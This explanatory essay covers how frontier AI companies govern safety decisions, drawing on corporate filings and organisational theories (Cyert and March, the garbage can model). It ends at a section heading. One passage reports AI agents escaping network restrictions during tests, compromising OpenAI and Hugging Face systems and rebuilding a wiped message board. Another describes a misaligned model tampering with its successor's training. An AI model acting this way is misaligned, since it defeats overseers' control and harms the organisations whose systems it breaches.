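# How frontier AI companies make strategic decisions that bear on safety

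## Which decisions matter for safety, and who has the formal power to take them?

Frontier AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Microsoft AI, train AI models at or near the highest capability available at the time. Their decisions bear on safety because the models can help people do serious harm, or act harmfully on their own. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, made one such decision in November 2026 as it became a listed company. It offered the public 980 million shares at $83 each (Anthropic, 2026), and Revell (2026) reported the start of trading in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO*. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a filing for prospective investors, also provides for a single share that was not for sale, earns nothing and belongs to a company organised by the seven co-founders.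 That share carries 50.1% of the votes on matters that go to shareholders generally, so on those matters it can outvote all the other shares combined.

Those votes did not change any model that day, but they help to choose directors, who choose the chief executive. Anthropic's chief executive has a say in whether a new model is safe enough to release.

Some decisions that matter for safety concern the company itself, such as choosing a leader or changing the legal structure. Most of the others concern its models: how to divide computing power between products and research, whether to start or stop a training run, whether staff may use a new model inside the company, and whether to release it. The company can also rewrite the safety rules that govern these decisions about models.

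Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the size of AI's risks depends heavily on the people who build it, including their willingness to hold a model back when something looks wrong. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) adds the main qualification, that if one developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. Both can be true, because a lone pause may do little to reduce the world's total risk, but the company still decides whether its own model, with any flaws it has, keeps running.

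### From training run to release

A model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, that a computer uses to turn an input into an output. In the first stage of training, a program works through enormous amounts of text and other data and adjusts the weights until the model predicts it well. Reinforcement learning usually follows, in which the model attempts many tasks and a person or a program scores each attempt. The training process then adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely.

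Staff test the model during and after training, begin to use it in their own work, and at some point offer it to customers. The company can release the model through its own servers, where it can later withdraw access, or publish the weights, which is irreversible.

All of this needs computing power, which companies order years ahead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the company's first public filing, puts Anthropic's commitments at roughly $800 billion. Companies have to pay bills of that size from future revenue, so a decision about computing power probably limits their later choices about release. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, go further and argue that the capital behind the companies will prevent them from slowing down. Their claim is about incentives, and showing that those incentives prevailed would require evidence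 from particular releases.

Outsiders see the release of a model, but decisions made before any customer uses it, such as whether to restart a test after an incident, also matter for safety. Rosenbacke and colleagues, citing a UN-mandated panel's brief, report that between May and July 2026 AI agents (models that carry out tasks on a computer on their own) got round network restrictions during training and security tests inside OpenAI. The agents compromised parts of the systems of both OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI rebuilt the service the agents had been using, wiped the message board on which they had communicated, and restarted the tests. Within days the agents had built a new board.

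Internal use carries a further risk because staff may rely on a model to help build and test its successor. A model with bad aims could tamper with the successor's training or with the evidence about its safety. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates catastrophic harm from certain kinds of misbehaviour as more likely in internal use than in external use, and describes a review before internal use. The public may learn of such risks late, because Anthropic's policy gives it 30 days to publish an analysis after it determines that a model already in internal use could pose significantly greater risks than those it has analysed before.

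### Safety frameworks and public benefit corporations

A safety framework is a company's published set of rules linking dangerous capabilities to required safeguards. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, compared twelve of these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Nine used capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability at which the framework requires stronger safeguards or a halt. All six companies named above had published conditions for halting a release, and all but xAI had also published conditions for halting development.

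Some thresholds are fairly concrete, such as Anthropic's for models that could significantly help people with, say, an undergraduate science degree to make and use chemical or biological weapons. Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is harder to pin down. A model crosses it if it could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five of theirs. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the normal rate and automation is a plausible cause.

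"Double" here means two years' progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year computing power triples and algorithms become three times as efficient. Effective scale then grows 9-fold (3 × 3), and a year at double speed would bring 81-fold growth (9 × 9), not 18-fold. Deciding whether progress has reached that speed, or is about to, takes a good deal of judgement, and according to the policy's change log the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

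These documents began as voluntary promises, and Anthropic still describes its own as voluntary. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large developers to write, publish and comply with a framework. OpenAI has both its older Preparedness Framework and a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which is meant to meet that law and the European Union's code of practice.

Company law separately provides for public benefit corporations, which are for-profit companies whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose along with shareholders' interests. Anthropic's purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, so that humanity benefits in the long run. Its directors must balance that purpose against shareholders' financial interests and the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects. The duty does not rank these interests or specify how much profit to give up for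 how much safety. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reported that the company's filing leaves it "wiggle room" on this commitment.

### Formal authority in late 2026

In an ordinary company, shareholders elect the directors, who appoint and can dismiss the chief executive, and the chief executive runs the business. Founders can change this by issuing shares with extra votes. In *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, Lichtenberg (2026) compares Anthropic's founder share with Zuckerberg's and Musk's older arrangements. Google DeepMind belongs to Alphabet, xAI to SpaceX and Microsoft AI to Microsoft, so the parent company's board is the one that matters for each of them.

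| Company | Who elects the board | Who approves a release | Who else can block one |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit | The chief executive or a delegate, on the advice of an internal Safety Advisory Group | The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee |
| Anthropic | The Long-Term Benefit Trust elects a majority; the founders hold 50.1% of the votes for the rest | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The board; in one special case, the Trust |
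| Google DeepMind | Alphabet's shareholders; Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold about half the votes | Google executives, with review by internal safety councils | Alphabet's chief executive and board |
| Meta | Meta's shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes | Senior Meta executives | Zuckerberg, as chief executive; the board |
| xAI | SpaceX's shareholders; Elon Musk has voting control | xAI's management, under Musk | Musk; SpaceX's board |
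| Microsoft AI | Microsoft's shareholders, none of whom has control | Senior Microsoft executives | Microsoft's chief executive and board |

The public record is much fuller for Anthropic and OpenAI than for the other four.

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company, elects and removes a majority of the directors through a special class of shares. The trustees elect their own successors, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. The founders' share governs the election of the remaining directors. Employees have their own class of shares, which votes on only a few matters, but Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing founders and employees together to overrule the Trust.

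Every three to six months, Anthropic's specialists draft a Risk Report and colleagues criticise it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and what development or release may follow, before sending the report to the board and the Trust. The Trust does not normally approve models, but both it and the board must approve the report when the case for going ahead relies heavily on "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to dangers that rivals' models already create. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* also highlights this requirement. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy itself, which need the board's approval after consultation with the Trust.

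OpenAI's arrangements date from a restructuring in October 2025, which left the nonprofit Foundation with the power to appoint the board of the public benefit corporation that runs the business. The company's Frontier Governance Framework forbids deployment if the risk that remains after safeguards exceeds an acceptable level, until further measures reduce it. It refers readers to the Preparedness Framework for details of who decides. Under the April 2025 version of that document, the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations and the chief executive or a delegate makes the final decision. The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has a stronger power on paper, because terms that the company agreed with state attorneys general in 2025 let it halt a release that the company's own thresholds would allow. The committee's role in revising the Frontier Governance Framework looks weaker.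 OpenAI's legal department runs that process and presents material changes to the committee "for oversight", whereas Anthropic's policy requires a board's approval.

Few outsiders have formal power to stop a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues observe that at most laboratories, an outsider can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything.

### Argument or coalition?

A technical safety argument or a coalition may determine whether someone with the authority to stop a model does so. A technical safety argument is a claim about what a model can or will do, based on tests, incidents or theory, that someone offers as a reason for a decision. An example is "The agents rebuilt their message board within days, so the tests should stop." A coalition is a set of people or groups who act together to get a decision although their goals differ. For example, a researcher who fears an accident and a lawyer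 who fears a lawsuit can push through the same delay without agreeing about the model.

Arguments and coalitions often both shape a decision, since a good argument can win over the people a coalition needs, and chance and outside pressure also matter. If the argument was decisive, different test results would have led the same people to another decision, whereas if the coalition was decisive, different people would have reached another decision from the same results.

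Knowing who has the formal power to approve a decision does not explain why they approved it. The results of using a legal power also may not last. OpenAI's board had the power to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023, but five days later he was set to return.

The rules also leave much to officers' judgment. Anthropic's officers must judge whether a risk assessment is adequate. OpenAI's must reach "a holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" on whether a model has crossed a threshold. Two honest people could read the same test results and disagree, so the decision can depend heavily on who holds the post and whom they listen to.

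Many decisions are made before anything reaches the people with formal authority. Rosenbacke and colleagues describe a release as the last of what may be hundreds of decisions, including which evaluations to run and which incidents to class as minor. OpenAI's engineers noticed some unauthorised traffic in May 2026 but did not understand what it meant until an audit in July. During those two months, a senior person with full authority to stop the tests had little reason to do so. Rosenbacke and colleagues would treat any power to stop a model as only a claim until someone has used it or tested it under independent observation. This standard is demanding, because a veto can shape behaviour without being used, but it is reasonable, because outsiders cannot easily tell whether people respect a veto or ignore it.

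In early October 2026, shortly before the share sale, the Trust had the right to elect a majority of Anthropic's board but did not have a working majority on it. It could fill four of the seven seats, as loops set out, but one of the four had been empty since a resignation in May. That left three directors elected by the Trust and three elected by shareholders, including Dario and Daniela Amodei. The company's charter gave the chief executive the deciding vote in a tie.

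## How do people with different goals inside a firm reach one decision?

Most disagreements inside a company never come to a vote. People settle or avoid them through budgets, schedules and appointments. The best-known account of how this happens is *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), by the economist Richard Cyert and the political scientist James March, who were colleagues at what is now Carnegie Mellon University. *Cyert, March, and the Carnegie School* (Augier, 2009) traces their project to attempts to explain how firms with few competitors set prices.

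Economists had usually treated a firm as a single decision-maker who knows the options and picks the most profitable one. Cyert and March thought managers have too little information and time to do that, and also want different things.

### What keeps a coalition together

*A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* starts from the premise that individuals have goals and groups do not. In a hypothetical AI company, the head of research wants to train a larger model, the head of sales wants to launch it in spring, the head of safety wants longer tests, and the main investor wants a return. None of those wishes is the company's goal. Outsiders use the term "the company's goals" for the terms on which these people currently agree to work together, and those terms can contradict each other. For example, managers may have promised customers a spring launch and the board a full round of tests without checking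 whether there was time for both.

People stay in the coalition because they get something in return, which Cyert and March call a side payment. A side payment can be money or a position. For example, the head of safety may accept a spring launch in exchange for a seat on the release committee. It can also be a promise about policy, such as OpenAI's 2023 promise of computing power to a safety team. Cyert and March thought that many side payments are policy promises, and that a firm forms its goals by bargaining over them.

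A promise tends to end up in a budget or a job description, and people then stop arguing about it. Augier describes how solutions that worked before become standard operating procedures, which staff reuse for similar problems. On most days, therefore, nobody renegotiates the whole bargain.

Spare resources make the bargain easier to keep. *A note on Cyert and March (1963) and Penrose (1959)* (Pitelis, 2007) defines slack as the difference between the resources a coalition receives and those it needs to maintain the organisation. Wages above what staff would have settled for are slack, and so are dividends above what shareholders would have accepted. At the invented company, slack might be unused computing power or a launch date that could be missed without much harm. With enough slack, the research team gets its training run and the safety team gets its tests without either having to win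 an argument with the other. Cyert and March wrote that "success tends to breed slack". When money runs short, old disagreements return even though nobody has changed their mind.

A decision needs the consent of only the dominant coalition, the group whose agreement is enough to commit the organisation. The members of this group can vary by issue. At Anthropic, for instance, two officers can normally clear a model for release, but they need the board's approval to change the safety policy.

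People often get into the dominant coalition by bringing in something the others need. *Bringing Politics Back In* (Levinthal and Pham, 2024) cites a study of university departments by Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik, who found that a department's share of outside grants and contracts was the best predictor of its power. Powerful departments also got larger shares of the university's own budget. Pfeffer and Salancik also argued that a dominant coalition can keep itself in power through the rules it writes and the information systems it designs.

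### Deciding without agreeing

Bargaining and slack do not make people's goals consistent. Cyert and March call living with this inconsistency "quasi-resolution of conflict". In *Content and process*, a review of research on conflict in organisations, Gaba and Joseph (2023) stress that on this view members' goals never truly align.

A firm can live with conflicting goals by dividing a problem among its teams. The safety team decides which tests to run, the sales team decides what to promise customers, and each makes sensible choices about its own part. Cyert and March call this local rationality. The teams' choices may still conflict, for example if sales promises a release date that leaves too little time for the tests.

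A firm can more easily tolerate conflicting goals if each department only has to reach an acceptable level on its own goal. If the safety team asks for eight weeks of testing and the sales team asks for a certain amount of revenue by the end of the year, several launch dates will probably satisfy both. The two teams then don't have to agree on how much revenue a week of testing is worth. Settling for a good enough result is called satisficing.

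Managers can also deal with conflicting demands at different times, a practice called sequential attention. They might push for sales in spring, then for safety in autumn after something goes wrong, without comparing the two decisions. Gaba and Joseph report studies in which poor results on a lower-priority goal drew a response only when the higher-priority goal was going well. Sequential attention spares managers thought and argument, but their decisions may be worse than if they had compared the demands directly.

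Cyert and March also thought that managers avoid uncertainty where they can. They react to the problem in front of them instead of forecasting and planning for the distant future, and they use contracts, budgets and industry customs to make the near future more predictable. Such a custom may partly explain why AI companies' safety frameworks resemble each other, although the law now also pushes the companies in that direction.

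Managers usually start looking for something new because they have missed a target. Cyert and March call this problemistic search, and *Structuring the situation* (Greve, 2023) sets out its stages. Managers compare a result with the level they regard as good enough and, if it falls short, look for a remedy close to the symptom and to what they already do. They consider options one at a time and stop at the first that looks sufficient. If nothing nearby will do, they search more widely or in vulnerable parts of the organisation.

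Suppose testing has overrun at the invented company. Someone will first propose renting more machines or dropping a test that duplicates another. People will ask whether the launch date was realistic, or whether the model itself is the problem, only after such fixes fail. OpenAI's first response to its agents' message board followed this pattern. It wiped the board, which treated the symptom, and the fix lasted only days.

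### How the target moves

Everything in problemistic search depends on where the target is. Greve elsewhere describes the aspiration level as the borderline between perceived success and failure, and in Cyert and March's theory the borderline moves. Luo and Shinkle (2024), in *Environmental Context and Organizational Aspiration Determination*, restate their rule:

Aₜ = a₁Aₜ₋₁ + a₂Pₜ₋₁ + a₃Cₜ₋₁

Here A is the goal, P is the firm's own result, C is the result of comparable firms, and t − 1 marks the previous period. The new goal is a weighted average of the old goal, the firm's last result and the last result of comparable firms, with three weights between 0 and 1 that add up to 1.

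A hypothetical company aims to test for 8 weeks before each release. Last time it tested for only 5 weeks, and its main rival tested for 2. If it sets its new goal by giving a weight of 0.5 to the old goal, 0.3 to its own result and 0.2 to the rival's, the new goal is 0.5 × 8 + 0.3 × 5 + 0.2 × 2 = 5.9 weeks.

If the company tests for 5 weeks again and the rival for 2, the next goal is 0.5 × 5.9 + 1.5 + 0.4 = 4.85 weeks. The same 5 weeks that used to count as a failure now beats the goal, so the company stops looking for ways to test longer. After a third round the goal is 4.325 weeks, and if nothing else changes, it settles at 3.8.

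That calculation assumes the company keeps testing for 5 weeks even after its goal has dropped below 5. Managers who satisfice might stop testing once they reach the goal. The table compares these two cases with a third, in which the company keeps testing for 5 weeks but the rival tests for 8 weeks from the start.

| Hypothetical case | Goal after round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | In the long run |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
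| Company always tests for 5 weeks, rival for 2 | 5.9 | 4.85 | 4.325 | 3.8 |
| Company tests for 5 weeks until its goal is lower, then only for as long as the goal; rival for 2 | 5.9 | 4.85 | 4.28 | 2 |
| Company always tests for 5 weeks, rival for 8 | 7.1 | 6.65 | 6.425 | 6.2 |

If the company tests for no longer than its goal requires, the goal falls to the rival's 2 weeks. Once the company is meeting its goal, the gap between the goal and the rival's 2 weeks shrinks by a fifth each round, so the original 8 weeks slow the decline but don't prevent it. With a careful rival, the goal stays above 5 weeks, and managers keep seeing a shortfall they need to fix.

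The weights also matter a lot. With weights of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 instead of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the first new goal would be 5 weeks, and the original shortfall would disappear in one round. With all the weight on the old goal, the target would stay at 8 weeks whatever anyone achieved. A written safety rule is in effect an attempt to keep the target fixed, and it works only as long as the people in charge do not revise it.

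The rule for setting the testing goal doesn't account for how long it takes to find a dangerous flaw in a model. If a technical safety argument shows that the tests need 8 weeks, it can affect the outcome only by persuading managers to set the goal in some other way. Weeks are also a poor measure of safety, since 8 weeks of shallow tests may find fewer flaws than 3 weeks of good ones. Greve notes that putting a number on a goal typically narrows managers' attention to what the number measures.

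*Aspiration-Level Adaptation in an American Financial Services Organization*, a 2002 field study by Mezias, Chen and Murphy, found that new goals tended to be higher when the previous goal was higher and when results were better relative to that goal. Luo and Shinkle studied the sales targets that US public companies used in setting executives' pay between 2006 and 2016. They found that the weight companies gave to the old target, their own recent results and the results of comparable firms varied with market conditions. In unstable markets, companies gave less weight to the old target and more to both sets of results. In markets with plentiful resources, they gave more weight to the old target and comparable firms' results, and less to their own. In complex markets, they gave more weight to their own results and less to the other two.

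The AI market is unstable and offers the leading companies plentiful resources. Both conditions should lead these companies to give heavy weight to rivals' results when they set goals, although the industry's complexity would have the opposite effect. However, sales targets are very different from safety tests, and nobody has estimated these weights for a safety goal at an AI company.

The evidence also supports the exact form of the rule less well than the idea behind it. Researchers who compared three versions, using six measures of performance, found that the weighted average explained firms' behaviour worst. They could explain it better by keeping a firm's comparison with its own past separate from its comparison with other firms. A company can be ahead of its own record and behind its rivals at the same time, and an average would hide that.

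### How well the theory has held up

Greve counts well over 200 studies of how firms respond to results above or below their aspirations, most of them about profit. When profit falls below the aspiration level, firms tend to make substantial changes, such as spending more on research, launching products, altering their strategy or looking for new partners. The evidence on narrower goals is more limited but shows a similar pattern. Firms that lose market share change their market position, and accidents lead to better safety.

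There is much less evidence about the steps in between. *Where to Search?* (2018) criticises most studies for using goals too broad to explain where managers look for a remedy. Low profit might have many causes, so a study that finds higher research spending after a bad year has not shown why managers chose research. Greve adds that few studies show how individual employees adjust the goals their organisation assigns them.

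Cyert and March originally expected unsuccessful firms to innovate more than successful ones, because failure would push them to search for solutions. As Pitelis recounts, they conceded that the evidence of the time did not support this, and suggested that successful firms innovate too because slack pays for projects that would be cut in leaner years. That is plausible, but it makes their theory harder to test, because almost any record of change is consistent with a theory in which both failure and success produce change.

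Gaba and Joseph find a similar gap in the theory, which does not specify when managers will use slack to avoid conflict and when they will use it to try something new. They also note that researchers usually infer conflict from the situation instead of measuring it. A case study of Motorola is one of the few exceptions. Headquarters and a new division saw a technology as an opportunity, while an established division saw it as a threat. Motorola responded by separating the units, which let each pursue its own technology and turned the internal argument into competition between them.

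Managers may also refuse to recognize a failure. When results are mixed, some will choose the comparison that makes them look good, and Gaba and Joseph report that this hinders the search for solutions. Safety failures should be easier to ignore than poor profits, since a danger that nobody has tested for does not appear in the accounts.

### When internal politics helps

Levinthal and Pham used a simulation to test whether a company does better when its leaders seek the good of the whole and ignore departmental interests. The simulated company has three divisions, each selling in its own market. Headquarters makes two choices that bind all three: a common policy, such as a core technology, and a measure for judging the divisions, such as growth or profit. Each division makes seven choices of its own and keeps adjusting them to suit its market and headquarters' decisions.

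A number δ between 0 and 1 sets how strongly the divisions' interests clash over the yardstick. A division's choices earn random payoffs between δ/2 and 1 if the yardstick suits it, and between 0 and 1 − δ/2 if it does not. When δ is 0, the two ranges are the same, so the yardstick gives no division a systematic advantage. When δ is 1, the ranges are 0.5 to 1 and 0 to 0.5, so a division never earns more under a yardstick that doesn't suit it than under one that does.

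Levinthal and Pham compared two ways for headquarters to make decisions. In the political version, each division backs whatever benefits it, and its influence equals its share of the company's total performance. In the other, a well-meaning leader with limited foresight picks whatever raises total performance.

The leader did better as long as the markets stayed the same size. When δ was above 0.5, about 85% of the political companies ended up with the yardstick they happened to start with. The divisions favoured by that yardstick performed better and so gained more say, which they used to keep it.

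The result changed when one market grew steadily from a third of the business to more than 90%. At low to moderate levels of conflict, the political companies now did better. By then all the divisions had adapted to the old strategy, so the leader expected large immediate losses from abandoning it and waited until the markets that strategy served badly made up more than 75% of the business. In the political companies, a new dominant coalition took over when that share reached 60–65%. At higher levels of conflict (δ above 0.5), the incumbents were so entrenched that the leader did better again.

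In Levinthal and Pham's simulation, politics helped only because it disrupted the fit between the old strategy and the divisions' habits. When the divisions could not adapt, the political companies did worse at every level of conflict. The simulation also shows that a sudden change of strategy can have a gradual cause. The market grew by the same small amount in every period, and the strategy flipped when power passed a threshold.

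Applying this to safety takes some care, because a division's power in the simulation comes only from its contribution to profit. A safety team that earned nothing would have no say, however good its arguments. Gaba and Joseph note that in real companies, power also goes to people who can deal with a firm's most pressing problems. A safety team should therefore gain influence when, for example, a regulator or a large customer demands evidence that a model is safe. The simulation also measures only commercial performance, and a company that adapts quickly to a growing market might also drop its precautions quickly.

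### What to expect of an AI company

If Cyert and March are right, managers at an AI company will attend to safety and growth in turn. In some periods they will focus mostly on adding safeguards and safety roles, and in others a rival's release will make speed the urgent problem. Promises made in one period may contradict those made in the next, even though no one decided to break them. It would count against the theory if meeting minutes showed that managers weighed a month's delay against an estimated reduction in risk and acted on the comparison.

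Safety spending is likely to rise when a company has slack, meaning spare money and computing power, and to come under pressure when it doesn't. A company with high revenue may still have little slack if it has ordered computing power years ahead.

The evidence for this prediction is mixed. Gaba and Joseph describe research on airlines by Gaba and Greve, who found that low profits made the airlines respond more strongly to a poor safety record. They reason that an airline in financial trouble might not survive a crash, so safety becomes part of staying in business. In a study of corporate governance ratings, by contrast, firms with both poor profits and poor ratings were the least likely to adopt the practices that the ratings reward. A bad governance rating seldom destroys a company, which may explain the difference. Whether a struggling AI company would protect its safety budget probably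 depends on whether its managers think a safety failure could destroy the company.

On this theory, an incident will lead to more reform than a warning will, the first remedy will stay close to whatever went wrong, and reform will stop once the remedy looks sufficient. OpenAI's pauses in 2026 came after incidents, which fits the theory. A failure can also change who decides. Gaba and Joseph cite a study by Desai, who argued that poor results increase the board's influence and force managers to compromise, while in ordinary times top managers can largely follow their own priorities.

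Learning from failure is dangerous if the first serious failure could be a catastrophe. Capability thresholds partly solve this problem, because they let a test result count as a missed target before anyone has been harmed. A technical safety argument can then prompt a search for a solution, provided that managers accept the result and don't move the threshold. This still assumes that people start with a problem and then look for a solution, an assumption that March dropped nine years later when he helped devise the garbage can model.

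## When does timing decide, and not argument?

In the garbage can model, a decision depends on which problems, proposals and people happen to meet while a choice is open. If timing was decisive, the same people would have decided differently on the same evidence if it had reached them a month earlier or later.

March developed the model with Michael Cohen and the political scientist Johan Olsen. All three had been at the University of California, Irvine, when it searched for a new dean in the late 1960s. Olsen later recalled that professors came to one meeting and missed the next because they were travelling. The search committee misread the silence of March, the current dean, as a lack of support for the candidates. It chose none of them, and the head of the committee took the job.

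*A Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Cohen, March and Olsen, 1972) describes "organised anarchies", which have three properties. Preferences are problematic, meaning they are vague or inconsistent and people often discover what they want by acting. Technology is unclear, meaning members do not understand how the organisation gets its results and so rely on trial and error. Participation is fluid, because people drift in and out of decisions as other demands on their time change. Universities were the main example, but Cohen and colleagues thought the description fitted part of almost any organisation some of the time.

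### Problems, solutions, people and occasions

The model has four streams that run more or less independently. Problems are whatever people inside or outside the organisation worry about, including their careers and status. Solutions are things somebody has already produced and would like to see used. Cohen and colleagues give the example of a computer, which they call "an answer actively looking for a question". Participants come and go. Choice opportunities are occasions when people expect the organisation to decide something, such as whether to hire a person or sign a contract.

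The "garbage can" of the title is a choice opportunity, into which people throw whatever they have at the time. In a meeting about a release date, people at an AI company might bring up a worrying test result, an engineer's long-standing plan for a monitoring tool and a quarrel about who reports to whom. Which of these they deal with depends partly on who turns up and which other meetings are taking place that week.

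People can then reach a decision in three ways. In a decision by resolution, they work on the problems until they solve them. In a decision by oversight, they choose quickly while the relevant problems are attached to other choices. ("Oversight" here means overlooking something, not supervising it.) In a decision by flight, problems delay a choice until they become attached to a different one. People then make the original choice without solving those problems.

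### A choice worked by hand

Cohen and colleagues turned this into a computer simulation with 10 decision makers and 20 periods. One choice and two problems arrive in each of the first ten periods, for a total of 10 choices and 20 problems. The decision makers have 5.5 units of energy, or effort, between them in each period. The program multiplies this by a "solution coefficient" of 0.6, which stands for how easily people can find solutions, so 3.3 units are effective per period, or 66 over the whole run. Each problem needs 1.1, 2.2 or 3.3 units, depending on whether the run has a light, moderate or heavy load, so solving all 20 takes 22, 44 or 66 units. Even under a heavy load, there is just enough energy to solve every problem.

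The organisation makes a choice as soon as

0.6 × (energy spent on it so far) ≥ (energy each problem needs) × (problems attached to it now)

The left side can only grow, but the right side can fall to zero in a single period because problems move between choices. In every period, each problem goes to the choice within its reach that looked closest to completion at the end of the previous period, and each decision maker follows the same rule.

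Suppose a company has to decide whether to release a model, and two problems are delaying the decision. Testers cannot rule out that the model would help someone build a weapon, and the security team lacks the staff to protect the weights. Under a heavy load, each problem needs 3.3 effective units of energy. Three people can work on this decision and no other. Each has 0.55 units of energy per period, so together they contribute 3 × 0.55 × 0.6 = 0.99 effective units per period. By the end of period 2, other staff have brought next year's computing budget to within 1 unit of completion.

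| Period | Problems attached to the release | Energy needed | Effective energy spent so far | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 2 | 6.6 | 0.99 | 5.61 short |
| 2 | 2 | 6.6 | 1.98 | 4.62 short |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2.97 | Release approved, neither problem solved |

At the start of period 3, the budget looks closer to completion than the release does, so both problems move there. In a real company, this might mean that someone says the testing and staffing gaps are really questions of money, and everyone agrees to take them up in the budget talks. With no problems attached to it, the release then goes through by flight. Two other outcomes were possible with the same test results. If the problems had stayed with the release, the three people would have needed until period 7 to solve them. If the problems had already been with the budget when the release came up, the release would have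 gone through in period 1, by oversight.

### What happened in 324 runs

Cohen and colleagues simulated 81 kinds of organisation, varying the load, who had the most energy, which choices each person could work on and which choices each problem could reach. They ran each kind four times, changing the order in which problems and choices arrived. On average, the organisations made 9 of their 10 choices but left 12.3 of their 20 problems unsolved.

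The percentages below are the shares of choices that solved at least one problem. In the hierarchical arrangement, important problems can reach more choices than unimportant ones.

| Load | Problems can reach any choice | Hierarchical | Each problem can reach only one choice | All |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light | 38% | 61% | 65% | 55% |
| Moderate | 4% | 27% | 60% | 30% |
| Heavy | 35% | 23% | 50% | 36% |
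| All | 26% | 37% | 58% | 40% |

Organisations solved problems most reliably when problems could not move from one decision to another. But problems then went longer without anyone considering them, and decisions usually took longer too. When both problems and people could move, they tended to move together, so the same people kept meeting the same problems.

In runs with a hierarchy, organisations made by flight or oversight 86% of the important choices that arrived early, compared with 54% of the unimportant ones that did. Cohen and colleagues connect this with the way important choices in large organisations often seem to "just happen". Organisations solved 25% of the unimportant problems that arrived late, compared with 44% to 48% of problems that were important, early or both. Late arrival would therefore greatly hurt the chances of a technical safety argument that managers regard as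 minor, but have little effect on one they regard as major.

Cohen and colleagues also used the model to predict what would happen to universities that lost their slack. At a large, rich university, the share of choices that solved problems fell from 68% to 21%, then recovered to 65% as hard times continued. The recovery came from assumptions about the job market and about how many problems people brought to the university, not from better management. They joked that magazines would credit some president with guiding the university to "peace" and "progress". Accounts of how a chief executive turned a company around could contain the same mistake.

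### Does the simulation support the theory?

*Recycling the Garbage Can* (Bendor, Moe and Shotts, 2001) reran the program and found that its decision makers moved in lockstep, whereas in the written theory they meet by chance. It concluded that the simulation and the theory were incompatible. *An Agent-Based Representation of the Garbage Can Model of Organizational Choice* (Fioretti and Lomi, 2008) explains why the decision makers move together. They and the problems all head for the choice closest to completion, so they tend to arrive at the same time. When they leave together, the program can record a decision at which nobody is present. The theory gives solutions their own stream, but the program represents them only as the number 0.6. *Re-examination of "garbage can model" using multi agent simulator* (Inamizu, 2006) also found decision makers moving together when they were free to work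 on any choice.

In *Garbage Cans, New Institutionalism, and the Study of Politics*, Olsen (2002) replied that the critics' attempt to rescue the theory was alien to its spirit. According to Fioretti and Lomi, Olsen also defended the program's design because it conveyed how members of an organisation meet the same problems again and again. Organisations may work that way, but the program cannot be evidence of it, because its design makes people and problems move together.

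Researchers who rebuilt the program in 2015 found that it also failed to detect the three decision styles and sometimes made decisions without any decision maker. It started each choice as though a problem were already attached, perhaps to prevent such decisions. The published shares of decisions by resolution, flight and oversight are therefore doubtful as exact figures, but the count of unsolved problems does not depend on sorting decisions into styles.

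To test which results hold without the lockstep, Fioretti and Lomi built a version in which people, problems, solutions and choices wander at random over a grid and interact when they land on the same square. Five of the eight original results held, including the findings that most decisions solve nothing and that important choices are the least likely to solve problems. The finding that organisations solve important problems first did not. They explain the main result almost entirely by arithmetic, since a person, a choice and a solution will meet more often than all three will meet with a problem. The result is robust because it follows from random movement, but how randomly problems and people move in real companies is an open question.

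Knudsen, Warglien and Yi (2012), in *Garbage Can in the Lab*, replaced the simulated decision makers with people. They recruited 64 subjects in Denmark and Italy and divided them into groups of four. Each group faced 8 choices and 16 problems over 10 periods, and played ten rounds. Subjects saw how much effort each choice still needed and picked one to work on, while the computer moved the problems. The more problems a group solved, the better its members' chance of a cash prize, so they had no reason to work against each other.

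| | Human groups | Original rule | Random choices by computer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Problems solved, out of 16 | 2.98 | 2.64 | 6.04 |
| Choices made, out of 8 | 6.31 | 5.82 | 6.78 |
| Share made by flight or oversight | 62% | 60% | 42% |

Subjects picked the choice closest to completion 57% of the time and the one furthest from it 34% of the time. They did no better in the tenth round than in the first, although the problems and choices arrived in the same order every time. Interviews suggested that group members kept confusing one another by changing course. Simulated decision makers who chose at random solved about twice as many problems as the people did, so the groups' poor record was partly due to their behavior, not just a shortage of effort.

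The experiment is good evidence that sensible people with a shared goal can make many decisions and solve few problems. It is weaker evidence that this happens in companies, because the computer still moved the problems by the 1972 rule and nobody could object when a problem left. Evidence from workplaces is thinner. Takahashi (2023) reports that about half of respondents in Japanese surveys experience a situation designed to match decision by flight. *Relining the garbage can of organizational decision-making* (Glynn, Greve and Rao, 2020) cites a study of open-source software in which a small core of programmers worked among a larger group who moved from bug to bug. Hard bugs attracted fewer programmers, and bugs that already had many programmers attracted more.

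### How well AI companies fit

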